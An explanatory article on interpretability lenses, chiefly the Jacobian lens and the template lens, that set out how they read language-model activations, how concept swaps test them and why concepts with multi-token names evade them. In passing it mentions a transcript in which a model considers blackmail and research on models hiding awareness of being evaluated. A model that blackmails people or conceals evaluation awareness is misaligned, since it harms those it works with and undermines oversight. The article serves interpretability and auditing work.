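# The limits of the Jacobian lens and other single-token readouts of language models

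## How the logit lens and the Jacobian lens read a model's hidden states

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers that people can't interpret just by looking at them. A lens translates one of these lists into a ranking of words. The oldest, the logit lens, dates from 2020. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They used it to argue that a language model keeps a small set of concepts that it can report, hold in mind and reason with, much as some neuroscientists think the human brain does. Their argument relies on the word rankings, which depend on a few choices in how the lens is built.

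### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, the units of a vocabulary that its developers fix in advance. A token is often a whole word or a piece of one. In Anthropic's Claude models, "spider" is a single token, while "crookedly" is split into "cr", "ook" and "edly".

At every token position the model keeps a vector, usually several thousand numbers long, which researchers call the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Part of the computation stays within one position. The other part, attention, carries information only from earlier positions to later ones. The vector starts at the bottom of the stack with little beyond the identity of the current token, and by the top it holds the model's prediction of the next token.

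Getting the prediction out takes one more step. The unembedding matrix, W_U, has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by the final vector gives every token a score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

next-token probabilities = softmax( W_U · norm(h_L) )

Here h_L is the residual stream at the final layer L, and norm rescales the vector to a standard size. The vectors at earlier layers have the same number of entries as h_L, but the model has no built-in decoder for them.

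### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens simply reuses the decoder from the top. For the residual stream h_ℓ at some intermediate layer ℓ,

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(h_ℓ) )

The result is the prediction the model would make if every layer after ℓ added nothing.

The logit lens works as well as it does because each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a direction that stands for "spider" halfway through the model has a fair chance of standing for "spider" at the end. This isn't guaranteed, because a model could be changed to rotate the vector at every layer and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights. It would make exactly the same predictions as before, but its logit-lens readouts would be gibberish.

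Some real models come close to that. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) could not get plausible predictions from two openly available models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, with the logit lens. In their example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, nothing interpretable appears before layer 21. They add that even where the logit lens seems to work, its outputs are hard to interpret because the form in which the model represents a feature can change from layer to layer, which they call "representational drift".

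Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a correction in front of the decoder. For each layer of a frozen model Belrose and colleagues trained an affine map, which is a matrix A_ℓ plus a constant vector b_ℓ:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) )

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the readout at layer ℓ matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This target works well for forecasting the output from the middle of the network, but poorly for seeing the steps on the way. When a question requires an unstated intermediate concept, training favours a map that predicts the final answer early over one that displays the concept. Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on such prompts.

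### The Jacobian lens, step by step

The J-lens also places a matrix between the layer and the decoder, but it takes the matrix from the model's own derivatives.

Start with the residual stream h(ℓ,t) at layer ℓ and position t, and nudge it by a small vector δ. The later layers carry the nudge upward. The final-layer vector shifts at position t and, through attention, at every later position t′ as well. For a small enough nudge the shift is proportional to it:

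shift in h(L,t′) ≈ [ ∂h(L,t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t) ] · δ

The bracket is a Jacobian matrix, a table of partial derivatives. If the stream has d coordinates, the table is d by d, and its entry in row i and column j gives the change in coordinate i at the top per unit change in coordinate j at layer ℓ. Multiplying the shift by W_U converts it into changes in token scores.

One could stop here and use the Jacobian of whichever prompt one happens to be studying. Gurnee and colleagues object that such a matrix mixes up two things: the model's general disposition to voice a concept, and the particular use it is making of the concept in that context. In a question about legs, a nudge along the spider direction might raise the score of "8" more than that of "spider". Averaging over many unrelated contexts should wash out the leg-counting and leave the disposition to say "spider". So they define, for each layer,

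J_ℓ = average over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of ∂h(L,t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t)

The average runs over one thousand sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles the model's pretraining data. Each sequence contains 8,256 pairs of positions with t′ at or after t. To avoid computing each pair separately, the published procedure sums the top-layer vectors over all positions, differentiates the sum with one backward pass per coordinate, and averages the result over source positions. For sequences of this length, the result is 64.5 times the average in the formula, but the norm step removes this constant factor. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model behind most of the results, the default lens stops one layer short of the top because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

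To read an activation (the residual-stream vector at one layer and position), one multiplies it by the matrix and decodes as usual:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens. The logit lens is therefore the special case in which later layers pass a change through unaltered. This is nearly true for layers near the output, where the two lenses agree, but they diverge in earlier layers.

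Because the average includes later positions, a token that ranks high in a J-lens readout is one that the activation makes the model more likely to produce now or later, across typical contexts, and not necessarily a likely next word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, draws the same distinction between the logit and tuned lenses, which mainly estimate the next token, and the J-lens, which characterises an activation's influence on outputs.

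### An invented example with two coordinates

A toy model with invented numbers shows how the lenses can disagree. Its residual stream has two coordinates, its vocabulary has three tokens ("web", "spider" and "eight"), and its activation at some middle layer is h = (3, 1).

Suppose the corpus contains two prompts. On prompt A, the Jacobian sends a vector (x, y) to (x + y, x). On prompt B, it sends (x, y) to (−x + y, x). Their average, J, sends (x, y) to (y, x), because the contributions +x and −x to the first coordinate cancel. For h = (3, 1), this gives Jh = (1, 3).

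| Token | Row of W_U | Score under the logit lens | Score under the J-lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| web | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| spider | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| eight | (−1, 1) | −2 | 2 |

The table leaves out the norm step, which here divides both vectors by the same number, so it cannot change the tokens' order. With the norm and softmax included, the logit lens gives "web" 66%, "spider" 27% and "eight" 7%. The J-lens gives "spider" 49%, "eight" 31% and "web" 20%.

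Prompt A's Jacobian turns h into (4, 3), which puts "web" first with a score of 4. Prompt B's turns h into (−2, 3), which puts "eight" first with a score of 5. "Spider" comes second both times, with a score of 3. It comes first only under the averaged Jacobian, because averaging partly cancels the effects that depend on the prompt and keeps the steady one. Averaging is meant to do this, but it also means that the top word of a J-lens readout can be one that no single prompt's Jacobian would rank first.

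### Lens vectors and the J-space

Each row of W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one token and is a direction in the residual stream at layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. In the example above, the lens vector for "spider" is (1, 0), the one for "web" is (0, 1) and the one for "eight" is (1, −1). A token's score is the inner product of its lens vector with the activation, up to the rescaling. Researchers can therefore check an activation for a single concept without ranking the whole vocabulary.

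A ranking tends to be redundant, because lens vectors for related tokens overlap and rise together. To get an inventory of distinct concepts, Gurnee and colleagues instead look for a few lens vectors whose weighted sum approximates the activation. But the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens vectors can usually produce any activation in many ways. Even h = (3, 1) from the example equals both 3 × spider + 1 × web and 3 × eight + 4 × web. Both sums use two lens vectors with nonnegative weights, but only the first includes "spider".

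Gurnee and colleagues require the sum to use only a small number k of lens vectors, with no negative coefficients. The J-space at a layer is the set of all activations that can be written this way. They usually set k to at most 25, roughly the number of lens vectors they found meaningfully active at once, and concede that this value is "somewhat arbitrary". As the example shows, some activations still have more than one decomposition under these conditions, but the conditions rule out most decompositions and avoid the trivial result that every activation lies in the J-space.

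The nonnegative sums of a given set of k lens vectors form a cone with its tip at zero. The J-space is the union of these cones over every choice of k tokens. Despite its name, it is not a linear subspace, because a subspace contains the sum of any two of its members and the negative of each. With k = 1, the J-space of the invented model consists of three rays, one along each lens vector. The sum of the vectors for "spider" and "web", (1, 1), lies on none of these rays, and neither does the negative of "spider", (−1, 0). In a real model, two activations may each be a sum of 25 lens vectors with none in common, and their sum may then need 50.

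Any activation can be split into its J-space component, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder. In practice, an approximate search algorithm called gradient pursuit finds the component, which accounts for only a small share of a typical activation's variance. In the paper's formal appendix, the text specifies sums with nonnegative coefficients, but the formula uses the linear span, which also allows negative ones. The experiments use the nonnegative version.

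*Understanding AI from the Inside* uses "J-space" to mean the range of layers in which the lens works best. In the original paper, however, the J-space exists at every layer, and the layers in that range are called the workspace layers. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the paper found that readouts carry abstract content from about 38% to about 92% of the way up the model.

### Ablation, the swap and the spider

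A readout alone cannot show that the model uses what the lens finds, because a vector might correlate with the concept of a spider but play no part in producing the answer. Gurnee and colleagues test for a causal role by editing activations along lens vectors and letting the rest of the computation run.

In an ablation they remove an activation's component along a lens vector v:

h′ = h − (⟨v,h⟩ / ⟨v,v⟩) · v

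Ablating a concept edits the activation so that its inner product with the concept's lens vector v is zero. The ablations target single concepts, chosen sets of concepts, or the handful of lens vectors most active at each position. Steering instead adds a multiple of v to the activation to introduce the concept.

The swap does both at once. Call the lens vector of the concept to take out v_a and that of its replacement v_b, and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. Then

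c = V⁺h and h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amounts of v_a and v_b that together best reconstruct the activation h. These two amounts are the entries of c, and σ swaps them. The part of h orthogonal to both vectors doesn't change.

The pseudoinverse matters because lens vectors overlap. Take another invented case, in three dimensions, with v_a = (1, 0, 0) for "spider", v_b = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant" and h = (3.3, 0.4, 2). The inner product of h with the ant vector is 2.3, but 1.8 of that comes from the ant vector's overlap with the spider vector. The pseudoinverse corrects for this overlap and gives c = (3, 0.5), meaning that h contains 3 of the spider vector and 0.5 of the ant vector. Swapping these two coefficients gives h′ = (2.3, 2.4, 2). The swap doesn't change the third coordinate, which would hold anything unrelated to the two animals.

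The paper's standard example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes with "8". The model needs the intermediate concept of a spider, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and the J-lens shows "spider" at middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider vector for the ant vector at all token positions, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

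Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the edit changes the answer directly, with no reasoning step in between, because the spider vector already contains some "8" and the ant vector some "6". On 50 questions of the same type, they swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers themselves at different depths. If the intermediate vectors worked only by carrying the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In the median case, the swap of intermediates took effect about 17 percent earlier, so the later layers still had to compute the answer from the swapped concept.

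The spider example is a favourable one, but the swap often works on other questions too. Over the 50 questions, with the replacement drawn at random from the same category, the answer matching the replacement ranked first in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. A 70% success rate is strong evidence that lens vectors take part in this kind of inference, but weaker evidence that each vector is the exact direction the model uses. A vector that only partly overlaps with the true direction would still shift the activation the right way, often far enough to change the answer.

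A similar pattern appears outside Anthropic's models. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives readouts from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, for the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Under the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. Under the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, then "legs" and "claws" replace it at layer 25. This supports the claim that the J-lens finds the intermediate earlier, but it is only one prompt, and without a swap the readout doesn't show whether Gemma uses the intermediate.

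### The workspace and the two limits

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. On that theory most of the brain's specialised processes run in parallel and outside awareness, and a piece of information becomes available to conscious thought when it enters a small shared store that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues ask whether some of a language model's representations play a comparable role, and they take no position on whether the model feels anything. They test for five properties:

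- Verbal report: the model can put the content into words. Asked to think of a sport, Sonnet 4.5 names rugby once a swap has replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby".
- Directed modulation: the model can bring a concept to mind on instruction. Told to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copies an unrelated sentence, it copies the sentence, and "orange" tops the readout.
- Internal reasoning: unspoken steps such as the spider steer the conclusion.
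- Flexible generalization: many operations can use the same content, so that one swap of France for China changes the model's answers about capital, language and continent.
- Selectivity: a large amount of routine processing goes on without any of this.

These are tests of the J-space, which is a stand-in for the workspace itself. The workspace would be whatever representations the model actually reports and reasons with. Gurnee and colleagues write that the lens "only approximately and incompletely captures the model’s underlying workspace structure". The first shortcoming they give is that it finds vectors only for "concepts that correspond to single tokens in the model’s vocabulary". These two statements describe different problems, although they appear together.

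The single-token limit exists because W_U has one row per token and so yields one lens vector per token. More data or exact derivatives would not remove it. A concept whose name takes two tokens has no lens vector of its own, however well the model represents it. "Prompt injection", the term for hidden instructions planted in text that a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection" in separate places on the list, and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for a general audience, describes the lens as finding a pattern "for every word in Claude's vocabulary". The entries are tokens, so this is accurate for "spider" but not for "crookedly", which is more than one token.

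The lens is also approximate for concepts with single-token names, and most of the reasons are visible in the formula. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes to an activation, but the readout multiplies it by the whole activation, which is not small. The lens also replaces nonlinear layers with J_ℓ, one fixed matrix for all contexts. Finally, averaging can cancel effects that matter. In the invented two-coordinate model, the first coordinate had a positive effect on "web" on one prompt and a negative effect on the other, so the effect vanished from the lens completely. A concept that has opposite effects in different contexts could fade from the readout in the same way, even if its name is a single common token.

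It can be hard to tell which of the two limits explains a given failure. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps fail mostly where the original concept's lens vector was already only weakly active. One explanation they offer is that the model's working representation of the concept doesn't coincide with any single-token vector, which can happen even when the concept has a one-token name. Varying the number of tokens in the hidden concept's name while keeping the type of question fixed would isolate the vocabulary limit more cleanly.

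## Photosynthesis and Tchaikovsky: concepts whose names take several tokens

The J-lens has a vector for "spider" but none for "photosynthesis", because the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits the longer word into several tokens. Whether a concept has a vector therefore depends on choices the tokenizer's developers made for other reasons.

### How the vocabulary limits the names

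Developers usually choose the vocabulary so that text can be encoded in few tokens. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which the developers trained a tokenizer on English, Japanese, Chinese and Korean text and searched for the mix of languages that best compressed held-out text in each. Compression favours strings that occur often, so a concept can matter a great deal to a model's reasoning but have a name too rare to get its own token.

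The same developers kept a standard rule that no token may cross a space, so "prompt injection" can't become a single token, however often it occurs. Because Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, the rule allows tokens for longer phrases in those languages.

The same name can also take a different number of tokens in different models. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, wrote 2,400 questions that each depend on an unstated concept, and counted the tokens in the concept's name under five open models. Gemma 3's tokenizer splits the name into two tokens in 81% of the questions, against about 72% for the Llama and Qwen tokenizers. These figures probably understate the differences that matter for a lens, because the study kept only names of two to four tokens under all five tokenizers. This excludes any name that is a single token in one model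 and several in another.

Tokenizers also differ in how they split numbers. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), which examines how models choose among numbered options, notes that 1 and 10 share their first token when the tokenizer splits numbers into digits. In a model with such a tokenizer, the lens entry "1" could stand for 1, 10 or 17.

Some concepts have the opposite problem, because several different tokens can each name them. The J-lens readouts in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) use groups of tokens, because "evaluation" is one token with a space before it, another without the space and a third with a space and a capital E. Translations add more tokens. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) sums logit-lens probabilities over synonyms in 13 languages to follow a concept through the multilingual model Aya-23. A researcher who searches for only one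 of these forms can miss a concept that appears in the readout under another.

A concept can sometimes be read through a token from another language. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the antonym of "small", the middle layers showed the English tokens "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer to the Chinese character for "long". So a concept may be readable even if its name takes several tokens in the prompt's language, as long as the model also represents it through a language where the name is a single token.

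### What a long name leaves in the readout

The readout often contains only the first piece of the name. On a question whose hidden intermediate was photosynthesis, the closest J-lens entry was "phot". On a transcript in which the model considers blackmail, the top J-lens entries included "black" and "ext".

A reader can tell that "Phot" is a fragment, but could mistake "black", an ordinary word, for a complete readout about colour. In an example from Gong and colleagues, the hidden concept is a black hole and the answer is "event horizon". The J-lens ranks "black" eighth at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, but that token could also be the start of another phrase, such as "black coffee".

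Whether a fragment appears also depends on how the question is worded. Gong and colleagues wrote 1,518 of their questions in three forms that asked for the same fact. They checked how often the first token of the hidden concept's name reached the J-lens top ten at any of the middle layers they had selected for the model.

| Model | Plain question | Description first | Explicit instruction to retrieve |
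| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 72% | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3% | 19% | 11% |

No wording is best for all three models. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the intermediate concept under these prompts, in which case it would be correct for the lens to show nothing. We can't determine from the readout alone whether this is so.

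If every part of a name is a common word, the parts can appear as separate entries, as "prompt" and "injection" do, and a ranked list doesn't show which entries belong together. A readout containing "black", "white", "hole" and "dwarf" would be compatible with black holes, white dwarfs, white holes and black dwarfs, all of which physicists discuss.

Third, the concept may be spread over many tokens, none of which stands out. Gurnee and colleagues expect this for some abstract concepts, even where the model represents the concept as a single direction. This pattern is the hardest of the three to notice because it looks much like noise. The researchers report that they can't make sense of the top tokens at some positions and layers. They don't know whether the cause is noise from the averaging, a concept without a single-token name, or real content that they failed to recognise.

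### The name-length experiment

To measure how much longer names degrade the results, Gurnee and colleagues wrote 126 prompts similar to the spider question, with hidden intermediates whose names were one to four tokens long. For the readout test, they counted how often a lens placed the intermediate in its top ten. For the swap test, they used 112 pairs of concepts, 53 with single-token names and 59 with longer ones. They swapped the two concepts in each pair across all the workspace layers and counted how often the model's answer changed to match.

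The J-lens read single-token intermediates well, but its success fell sharply as names took more tokens. Swaps also worked much less often for multi-token concepts. Averaging the J-lens scores of all the tokens in a word didn't fix the readout.

Words that take more tokens also tend to be rarer, and a model might be worse at working out a rare concept. Separating the effect of rarity from that of name length requires a lens that doesn't depend on token boundaries. Gurnee and colleagues ran such a lens, the template lens, on the same prompts. It has a vector for each whole word, built from contexts in which that word comes next. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, in both readouts and swaps. The concepts with longer names were therefore present in the activations and usable, but the J-lens missed them.

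The samples are large enough to establish a sharp drop, but too small to show whether four tokens are worse than three. With 59 pairs and a success rate near one half, the 95% interval is about ±12 percentage points. If the 126 prompts were spread evenly over the four lengths, the interval for each length would be about ±17 points.

In the experiment's best-known example, a question describes Tchaikovsky only as the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker* and asks for his nationality. The model answers "Russian". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the template vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the answer changed to "German", and the reverse swap on a Beethoven question changed "German" to "Russian". Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of the two names, produced neither change. A vector that disposes the model to write "tch" evidently doesn't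 represent Tchaikovsky well enough for the swap to work.

This affects how to read the J-lens's better-known results. The 50 two-hop questions behind the 70% swap rate on Sonnet 4.5 all have single-token intermediates, and so do the six sets of prompts on which Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit and tuned lenses. That choice was sensible for comparing lenses that share a vocabulary, but the 70% rate applies only to concepts for which the lens has a vector. The rate would probably be lower for concepts chosen without regard to how many tokens their names take.

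Gong and colleagues removed the rarity problem in a different way. They took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and forced each into two pieces, so that "airport" became "air" and "port". Each whole word has its own J-lens vector, which served as the correct answer. They tested whether a vector made from the pieces was closer to that vector than to those of the other 499 words.

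| Vector built from | Picks the right word out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| The first piece alone | 29.0–58.2% |
| The mean of both pieces | 23.4–66.8% |
| The model's activations after it has read the split word | 98.0–99.8% |
| A random direction | 0.0–0.4% |

The ranges cover the five models. The pieces clearly carry information about the word, but using them to identify it gives the wrong answer at least a third of the time. Averaging the pieces' scores did better than using the first piece alone in four models and worse in Gemma. This is close to the averaging that Gurnee and colleagues tried, because the average of several inner products with an activation equals the inner product with the average vector. Averaging can evidently help a little when both halves are meaningful, as they are in "airport". It still ignores word order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector.

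The results for the model's own activations are the most informative part of the test. After the model reads "air" and "port" as two tokens, its activation aligns much more closely with the whole-word vector for "airport" than with any other word's. This suggests that the concept's direction hardly depends on how the tokenizer splits the word, and that the lens misses "photosynthesis" because it has no row for that word. However, the test only compares vectors and doesn't measure how often a lens would find the concept in the middle of a real question.

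### Why a whole-name vector is hard to compute

The obvious repair is to compute a J-lens vector for the whole name in the same way as for a single token. For a name with two tokens, w₁ and w₂, and an activation h, the probability that the model writes the name is

P(w₁ w₂ | h) = P(w₁ | h) · P(w₂ | h, w₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the effect of a small change in h then has two parts:

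∇ log P(w₁ w₂ | h) = ∇ log P(w₁ | h) + ∇ log P(w₂ | h, w₁)

The J-lens approximates something like the first part. It measures how a small change to the activation affects token scores in the existing text. The second part concerns a different text, in which the model has already produced w₁ and received it back as input. Gurnee and colleagues write that the gradient for a longer name requires sampling its initial tokens.

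This example uses invented probabilities to show how much the first part can leave out. One activation comes from a question about astronomy and the other from a conversation about breakfast.

| Activation | P("black") | P("hole") after "black" | P("coffee") after "black" | P("black hole") | P("black coffee") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astronomy | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.080 | 0.001 |
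| Breakfast | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.002 | 0.070 |

The two activations make "black" equally likely and differ only in the second factor, so a readout of the first factor can't distinguish them.

The J-lens's average includes effects on later positions, which may help with "hole" and "injection", since both words turn up in many places. But the tail of "photosynthesis" is a plausible next token almost nowhere except straight after "phot", and the thousand short texts behind the average can contain very few such places. A nudge towards photosynthesis therefore has almost no opportunity to raise the tail's score, which probably explains why the readout shows only the first fragment.

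For one chosen name, we could insert w₁ into the texts and differentiate again. The standard procedure yields the vectors for every token in the vocabulary at once, but we couldn't do the same for every sequence of tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion ordered pairs and a million billion triples, nearly all of them meaningless, so someone has to decide in advance which names to try. Also, once "phot" is in the text, the model is likely to continue with the rest of "photosynthesis" simply because few words begin that way. The second factor is then high whether or not the activation contained the concept, so we can learn little about h from its gradient.

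Gong and colleagues get around the difficulty by letting the model finish the name. Their method, Concept Lens, works in two stages:

- It takes high-ranking tokens from the J-lens as possible first tokens, shows the model the original question together with each of them, and collects the completions as candidate names.
- It asks the model to remember a candidate, has it read an unrelated sentence about Paris, and extracts a vector for the candidate from the activations on that sentence. It then scores the candidate by how well this vector, passed through the lens, agrees with the activation under study.

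The second stage is necessary because the first can succeed even if the original activation didn't contain the rest of the name. Given the correct first token and the question, the models completed the name exactly in 89.9% of cases, but they could have worked out the concept from the question. The score is meant to check whether the activation contained the rest of the name, because it doesn't depend on how probable the completion was.

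When the J-lens supplied the first tokens, the full method ranked the correct concept in the top ten at some layer in the selected range for 23.1% to 46.5% of the 2,400 questions, depending on the model. When Gong and colleagues added the correct name to the candidates, the figure rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%. Most of the misses therefore occur because the method fails to propose the name, rather than because it fails to recognise it. This makes the method much more useful to an auditor who already suspects a particular concept, such as blackmail, and can add its name to the candidates than to one who doesn't know what to look for.

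The vectors also have some causal effect on the model's answers. Swapping the hidden concept's vector for that of a partner concept brought the partner's answer into the model's top ten, and pushed the original answer out of it, in 15.7% to 59.0% of trials. Random directions of the same size did so in at most 1.6%. Reaching the top ten is easier than reaching first place, so these rates aren't comparable with the 70% for single-token swaps on Sonnet 4.5. Gong and colleagues caution that the model may answer a question without ever representing the concept that the question implies, in which case no lens could find it.

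### Long names, missing names and misaligned vectors

A longer vocabulary would solve only part of the problem, because a concept can be absent from a J-lens readout for three different reasons.

Photosynthesis and Tchaikovsky have established names that take several tokens, so a researcher can list the names and build a vector for each. Gurnee and colleagues note in their formal appendix that adding such vectors produces a strictly larger J-space. The J-space they measure for a given model therefore depends partly on its tokenizer.

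Other concepts have no short name. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two versions of a puzzle about ages, one of them self-contradictory, and the model answered both with "Noor is the youngest". On the contradictory version, Concept Lens read out "contradiction between the statements". The J-lens could at best return a word like "contradiction", without showing what contradicts what. No dictionary has an entry for the whole phrase, and no finite list could include every phrase of this kind.

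The problem is worse for directions that nobody would think to name. Gurnee and colleagues examined features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features. They used excess kurtosis to measure how strongly each feature's J-lens scores were concentrated on a few tokens. A feature for numerical limits had an excess kurtosis of 20.9, with "limits", "Limit" and "limit" among its top tokens. A feature for the loop variable in a countdown loop had an excess kurtosis of 0.3, and its top tokens were unrelated to loops.

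They take a low score to mean that a feature lies outside the J-space, and they describe the low-scoring features as mostly syntax and bookkeeping. That seems right for loop variables. But a concept that the model reasons with could also score low if it has no single-token name. The score measures how well a feature fits the vocabulary, so it can't distinguish a feature that doesn't belong in the workspace from one that belongs there but has no such name.

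Diffuse readouts can also come from the lens itself. In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) found that many autoencoder features give scattered or uninterpretable tokens under the logit lens, especially in earlier layers. They attribute this partly to the logit lens ignoring what later layers do with a feature. When they included those indirect effects, some of the same features produced coherent lists of tokens. The J-lens already includes indirect effects, but only averaged over many texts.

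In the remaining case, the concept has its own single token, but the model represents it along a direction other than that token's. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility for number words, on which their swaps mostly fail. Adding words to the vocabulary would not help in this case, because the word is already there.

Some evidence suggests that the misalignment does little damage for ordinary concepts. Gurnee and colleagues built a second vector for each hidden intermediate in 90 two-hop prompts, without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the same concept through different clues, and subtracted the average for all the intermediates. They split this vector into a sum of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. Swapping the 25-vector part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 60% for the single-token vectors. If the single-token vectors were badly misaligned,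 a combination of 25 vectors fitted to the concept should have done better.

The remainder, which is the part of the representation that the J-lens misses, held most of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer in 28% of trials. That fell to 6% when Gurnee and colleagues stopped the swap from altering the concept's lens coordinates in later layers. So even the remainder worked mostly through directions that the J-lens can read. The comparison covers only concepts with single-token names, such as China, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for concepts whose names take several tokens.

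## The template lens and the oracle lens: two attempts to read whole words and phrases

Gurnee and colleagues describe two extensions of the J-lens for concepts whose names take several tokens. The template lens replaces the derivative with an average over example passages and works for any word that someone lists in advance. The oracle lens needs no list because it uses a language model to propose phrases.

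### How to build a template

The template lens starts from a list of roughly 12,700 common words. For each word w, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to write short passages that lead up to w and stop just before it. For "photosynthesis", a passage might end with "plants make sugar from sunlight in a process called". The passages never contain w and vary in topic, framing and register, so ideally they have nothing in common except that w comes next.

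The researchers then ran the model under study over these passages and averaged its activations at the last position. This gives a mean vector μ_w(ℓ) for each word at each layer, which two corrections turn into the template vector:

t_w(ℓ) = (Σ_ℓ + λI)⁻¹ · (μ_w(ℓ) − μ(ℓ))

The subtraction, called centring, removes whatever the activations share across all the words. The multiplication, called whitening, corrects for activations varying much more in some directions than in others. The covariance matrix Σ_ℓ records that variation, and the small constant λ keeps the inverse stable.

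A made-up example with two coordinates shows why whitening matters. Suppose the mean for "photosynthesis" differs from the overall mean by (5, 1), and activations have a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The second coordinate is the stronger signal, because its difference is a full standard deviation and the first coordinate's is only half of one. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives (0.05, 1), which points almost entirely along the second coordinate.

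The template lens reads an activation by taking its inner product with every template vector at that layer and ranking the words by score, with no unembedding step. Swaps and steering work as they do for the J-lens. The template lens shows "photosynthesis" and "blackmail" as whole words, while the J-lens shows only fragments.

### Why an average can replace a derivative

Nothing in this procedure differentiates the model, so it isn't obvious that a template vector should resemble a J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues justify it with Stein's lemma, a result from statistics. If x is a Gaussian random vector with mean μ and covariance Σ, and g is a differentiable function, then

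E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ · E[g(x)(x − μ)]

where E is the average over x. In one dimension, the right-hand side is the covariance of x and g(x) divided by the variance of x, which is the slope of the straight line that best fits g. The left-hand side is the average slope of g itself. For Gaussian x the two are equal, so one can find an average derivative just by checking which values of x go with high values of g.

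Now let x be an activation and g(x) the probability that the model continues with w. The left-hand side is the average effect of a small nudge on that probability, which is close to what the J-lens computes for a single-token word. On the right, weighting each activation by the probability of w picks out the contexts in which w comes next:

E[g(x)(x − μ)] = P(w) · (μ_w − μ)

Here P(w) is the average probability of w. Apart from λ, the template vector is the average gradient divided by P(w), so the two point in the same direction.

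This holds only if the activations are Gaussian and the probability of w depends on x alone. In a language model, activations aren't Gaussian, and the later layers also use information from earlier positions, which x doesn't include.

The second failure is that a template vector can include features that correlate with the output but don't cause it. If the information that makes the model output w is at an earlier position, the current activation may still tend to have a certain feature in the same passages. The template vector will then include that feature, even though changing it wouldn't affect the output. A J-lens vector wouldn't include it, because the J-lens measures how changing the activation affects the output.

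The two lenses would differ somewhat even if the lemma applied exactly. Every passage stops right before w, so a template captures the model's tendency to output w next, while the J-lens also includes effects on later positions.

### Faults of the template lens

Gurnee and colleagues found that the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does, because both fit a linear predictor of the output. They suggest adding causal measurements to the template lens but haven't tried it.

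The lens is also unreliable at the top of the model, where predicting the next word should be easiest. On transcripts where the next word was in the template vocabulary, the lens ranked it in the top ten only 67% of the time. Normalising the activation first helped somewhat.

A small set of words also rank high on many transcripts where they seem irrelevant. Gurnee and colleagues delete these words from the vocabulary, which makes the readouts cleaner but also keeps the words from appearing when they are relevant.

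Finally, someone has to choose the words in advance, and each word requires a few hundred forward passes. At 200 passes per word, 12,700 words need about 2.5 million passes. The J-lens covers every token in the model's vocabulary with a single set of backward passes per layer.

The template lens is not clearly better than the J-lens for concepts that the J-lens can already name. It did slightly worse at readouts and modestly better at swaps on the prompts from the name-length experiment whose hidden concepts have single-token names, but better at readouts and worse at swaps on the original 50 two-hop questions. Its advantage is that it can also name concepts that the J-lens cannot. Other researchers can now check this on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, using the template lens in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a Hugging Face collection that also includes J-lenses for eight models.

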